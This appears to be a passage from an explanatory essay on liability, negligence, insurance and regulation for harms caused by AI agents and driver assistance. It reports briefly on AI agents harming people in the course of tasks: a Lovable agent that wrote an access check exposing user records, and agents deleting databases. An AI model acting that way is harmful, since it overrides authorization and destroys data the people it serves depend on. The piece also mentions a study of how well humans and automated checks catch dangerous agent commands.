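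Tesla's total bill is 5.7 times its share of the compensation. By the economists' reasoning, this would be the right amount if Tesla normally paid for about 18% of the harm it was responsible for. Outsiders cannot check that percentage, partly because Tesla often settles before trial. In September 2026 it settled a case in which a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a parked fire truck, killing the driver and injuring his brother. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the terms were confidential. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the family's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The settlement may have compensated the family well, but other buyers never saw the evidence that a trial would have made public.

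Critics of the Miami verdict have also proposed limiting punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, this cap would reduce the company's total bill from $243 million to about $170 million. Electrek argues that such a cap would weaken one of the few ways to make Tesla pay for overselling its systems, but acknowledges serious academic support for the opposing argument that excessive damages deter innovation.

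### How liability returns the loss, and where it fails

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. If the developer in the worked example had to cover other people's $60 loss, running the agent without the safeguard would cost the developer $62 a session, and the developer would add the safeguard. Holding the seller liable can also discourage careless use, because the seller would add the expected cost to its price.

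However, who pays affects who takes precautions. Only the seller can retrain the model, and the user is best placed to keep the agent away from live data. If the seller pays regardless of what the user does, the user has less reason to limit the agent's access. Dividing the damages, as the Miami jury did, gives both some reason to be careful, though each then pays for only part of the harm it could have prevented.

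Courts often require proof of negligence, meaning that the injurer failed to take reasonable care. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, someone is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. A developer who skipped the $5 safeguard would be negligent under this test, because the safeguard prevents $55.80 in expected losses.

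A developer who uses the safeguard passes the test and owes nothing for the $6 of harm that remains. This can encourage developers to run too many sessions. If the session were worth only $10, the developer would still gain $4.80 after paying for the safeguard and bearing their own loss, while other people would lose $6. Under strict liability, which makes the injurer pay even if they were careful, the developer would not run that session.

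Victims may also be unable to prove negligence. *Insurers could pull back from AI coverage* (2025), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken, points out that responsibility can be spread across developers, model providers, integrators and users. The logs that could show what went wrong usually belong to one of these parties, not to the victim.

Even weak liability can lead a developer to take cheap precautions. The developer will buy the $5 safeguard if they expect to pay for at least 6% of the harm to other people. If the safeguard cost $20, its total benefit to everyone would still exceed its cost, but the developer would buy it only if they expected to pay for at least 34% of that harm. Difficulties of proof reduce the share a developer expects to pay, so they matter most when safeguards are expensive.

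Contracts create another gap because, as Xu and colleagues noted, agent providers often refuse liability for the wider losses that follow from a failure. Such a disclaimer can be sensible between a seller and a user, because the seller doesn't know what the user's data is worth and the user can keep backups. Strangers aren't bound by it and can still sue the seller, but American courts often reject their negligence claims if they have lost only money, without injury or property damage. A shop that loses a day's sales because its supplier's agent caused an outage may therefore have nobody to sue except the supplier, whose own contract may limit what it owes.

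Disclaimers can also leave liability with someone who cannot pay for the damage. If a freelancer with $25,000 in savings runs an agent that exposes 45,000 people's records, the victims could recover about 56 cents each.

### When the harm exceeds the injurer's assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed people and companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they lack the assets to pay what a court orders. If a company worth $1 billion could cause $50 billion of harm, it can lose at most $1 billion, so it takes care as if the harm were $1 billion.

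Let x be what the company spends on safety each year, p(x) the resulting chance of a disaster, L the harm and A the company's assets. The company minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose that spending x million dollars a year makes the chance of disaster 1% divided by x, so doubling the spending halves the chance.

| What the company would have to pay | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year |
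|---|---|---|---|
| Only its $1 billion of assets | $3.2 million | 0.32% | $158 million |
| The full $50 billion | $22.4 million | 0.045% | $22.4 million |

The company in the first row spends about a seventh as much on safety, and a disaster is seven times as likely. It would also gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the harm from $50 billion to $5 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

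This calculation assumes that owners and managers care only about the company's money. Many would also want to avoid killing people, going to prison or ruining their own reputations. The leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the problem affects them only if the possible harm exceeds what they are worth. It is more pressing for the many small companies that build products on the leading companies' models. A large company can also recreate the problem by putting a risky product into a small subsidiary, since courts usually do not make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

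### Why insurers struggle when failures strike together

If small companies bought enough liability insurance, victims could recover their losses even when the company that harmed them was nearly broke. Insurers can offer this insurance cheaply when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $21 million would cover its claims in more than 99.9% of years.

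AI agents threaten this arrangement because they are prone to correlated failure, in which many users who rely on the same system are harmed at once. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Lovable, a platform for building software, that wrote an access check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

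Suppose all 10,000 insured businesses use the same model, and a single fault hits all of them once in 1,000 years. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, or $1,000 per customer, but it owes $10 billion when the fault occurs. If keeping money in reserve costs 5% a year, the reserve costs about $105 a year per customer when failures are independent and $50,000 when they all happen together.

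Most failures would fall somewhere between these extremes. If σ is the standard deviation of one customer's yearly loss, n the number of customers and ρ the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When customers' losses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), adding customers makes the average loss steadily more predictable. But if ρ is 0.01, the average loss for 10,000 customers varies about ten times as much as it would with no correlation, and adding more customers barely reduces that variation.

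Insurers also have few past claims to help them set prices. AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). But most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn little from it about how often agents delete databases.

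### Exclusions and new policies

Many older policies may cover AI losses because nobody thought to exclude them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, amid concern about correlated losses. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim that results from using AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

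In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard American insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick explains that they can remove cover when generative AI causes bodily injury, property damage or "personal or advertising injury", which includes defamation. The exclusions probably make little difference when an agent deletes a database, since standard general liability policies already don't count electronic data as tangible property. They matter more if an agent controls machinery or publishes a false accusation.

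By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use these exclusions, but a vice president at ISO's parent company did not know how many had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal she expected insurers to adopt them quickly in most types of policy. But she thought some would hold back because businesses that use AI everywhere would find a policy with a broad exclusion unattractive.

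Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers, by contrast, are largely clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. These policies cover losses such as data breaches and business interruption, but most require a security event, such as a break-in, so they might not cover a loss caused by an agent that exposes data using access its owner deliberately gave it. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that hit many organisations at once, which are the losses customers are least able to absorb.

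Other insurers sell policies to fill these gaps. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover problems such as AI models that perform worse than promised. In September 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Cowbell introduced a separate liability policy for small businesses that use AI agents. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, says it covers cases that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out.

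Fenwick compares this to the early history of cyber insurance, when insurers first covered hacking by accident, then excluded it and finally sold separate cover for it. If AI follows the same path, today's exclusions could lead to policies priced according to how carefully a business uses its agents. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* favours such pricing over exclusion. An insurer could, for example, charge less if a business keeps separate backups. But a small policy for a small business would do little about a failure that hits thousands of businesses on the same day.

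### Five ways to handle the losses

The best argument for strict liability is that victims don't have to prove carelessness, which is especially hard when the evidence is in a company's logs. Strict liability also discourages sessions whose benefit is smaller than the harm that remains after reasonable precautions. The main objection is that it does not work on companies that cannot pay. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 billion would spend only $3.2 million on safety under strict liability, and would need assets of $50 billion before it spent the full $22.4 million.

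Shavell showed that a negligence rule, under which a company owes nothing if it has taken proper care, can work better here. In this example, any company worth more than $12.5 billion would then find it cheaper to spend the $22.4 million than to risk liability. But courts would have to know what proper care is, and a company worth $1 billion would still ignore the standard.

Lawmakers could require companies to carry insurance, as nearly all American states do for drivers. An insurer covering the full $50 billion would charge at least $158 million a year if the company kept spending $3.2 million on safety, but as little as $22.4 million if the company raised that spending to $22.4 million. This would give the company a strong reason to be careful, provided the insurer could check what it was doing. But nobody sells that much cover. The global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion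 in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate that Claims Journal cites. Lawmakers could require less cover, but then the company and its insurer would both ignore any harm above the required amount.

A no-fault fund collects money from an industry and pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines this way, using a tax on each dose. A similar fund for AI could pay victims quickly even if they could not tell which company had caused the failure, and the government could lend to the fund after a large correlated failure. But if every seller pays the same levy per session, careless sellers pay as much as careful ones. Charging sellers according to their past failures would not help much, because a seller can be dangerous for years before a rare failure reveals it.

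Safety standards are the most promising of the five for harms too large for anyone to pay for. A regulator can demand precautions before a disaster and punish a company that skips them, so the company's incentive no longer depends on whether it could afford the damage. But it is hard to know what to require. In an Anthropic experiment, human testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the company's automated check, yet a regulator writing rules for coding agents in 2025, before that experiment, might reasonably have demanded that a human approve every action. Wang and colleagues found every type of failure in their study at both low and high levels of autonomy, so a rule that only limited autonomy would change the form of the failures without eliminating any type.

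A liability shield protects sellers from some or all lawsuits. Its supporters argue that liability can keep safer products off the market. Suppose an automated driving system would reduce deaths from 1,000 a year to 500. The maker could be sued over the 500 remaining deaths, but the 500 people it saved would not know to pay it for saving them. If the risk of lawsuits led the maker to withdraw the system, 500 more people would die each year.

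This argument depends on the product being safer, which researchers have not convincingly shown for partial automation. A liability shield would also remove much of the maker's reason to reduce deaths from 500 to 400, and leave victims to bear losses they did nothing to cause. A 2026 Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited lawsuits against makers of driver assistance, but it stalled in committee. A more defensible shield would apply only to sellers that met a demanding safety standard and let auditors count their failures. Courts could still hold a seller liable if it concealed failures or fell short of the standard.
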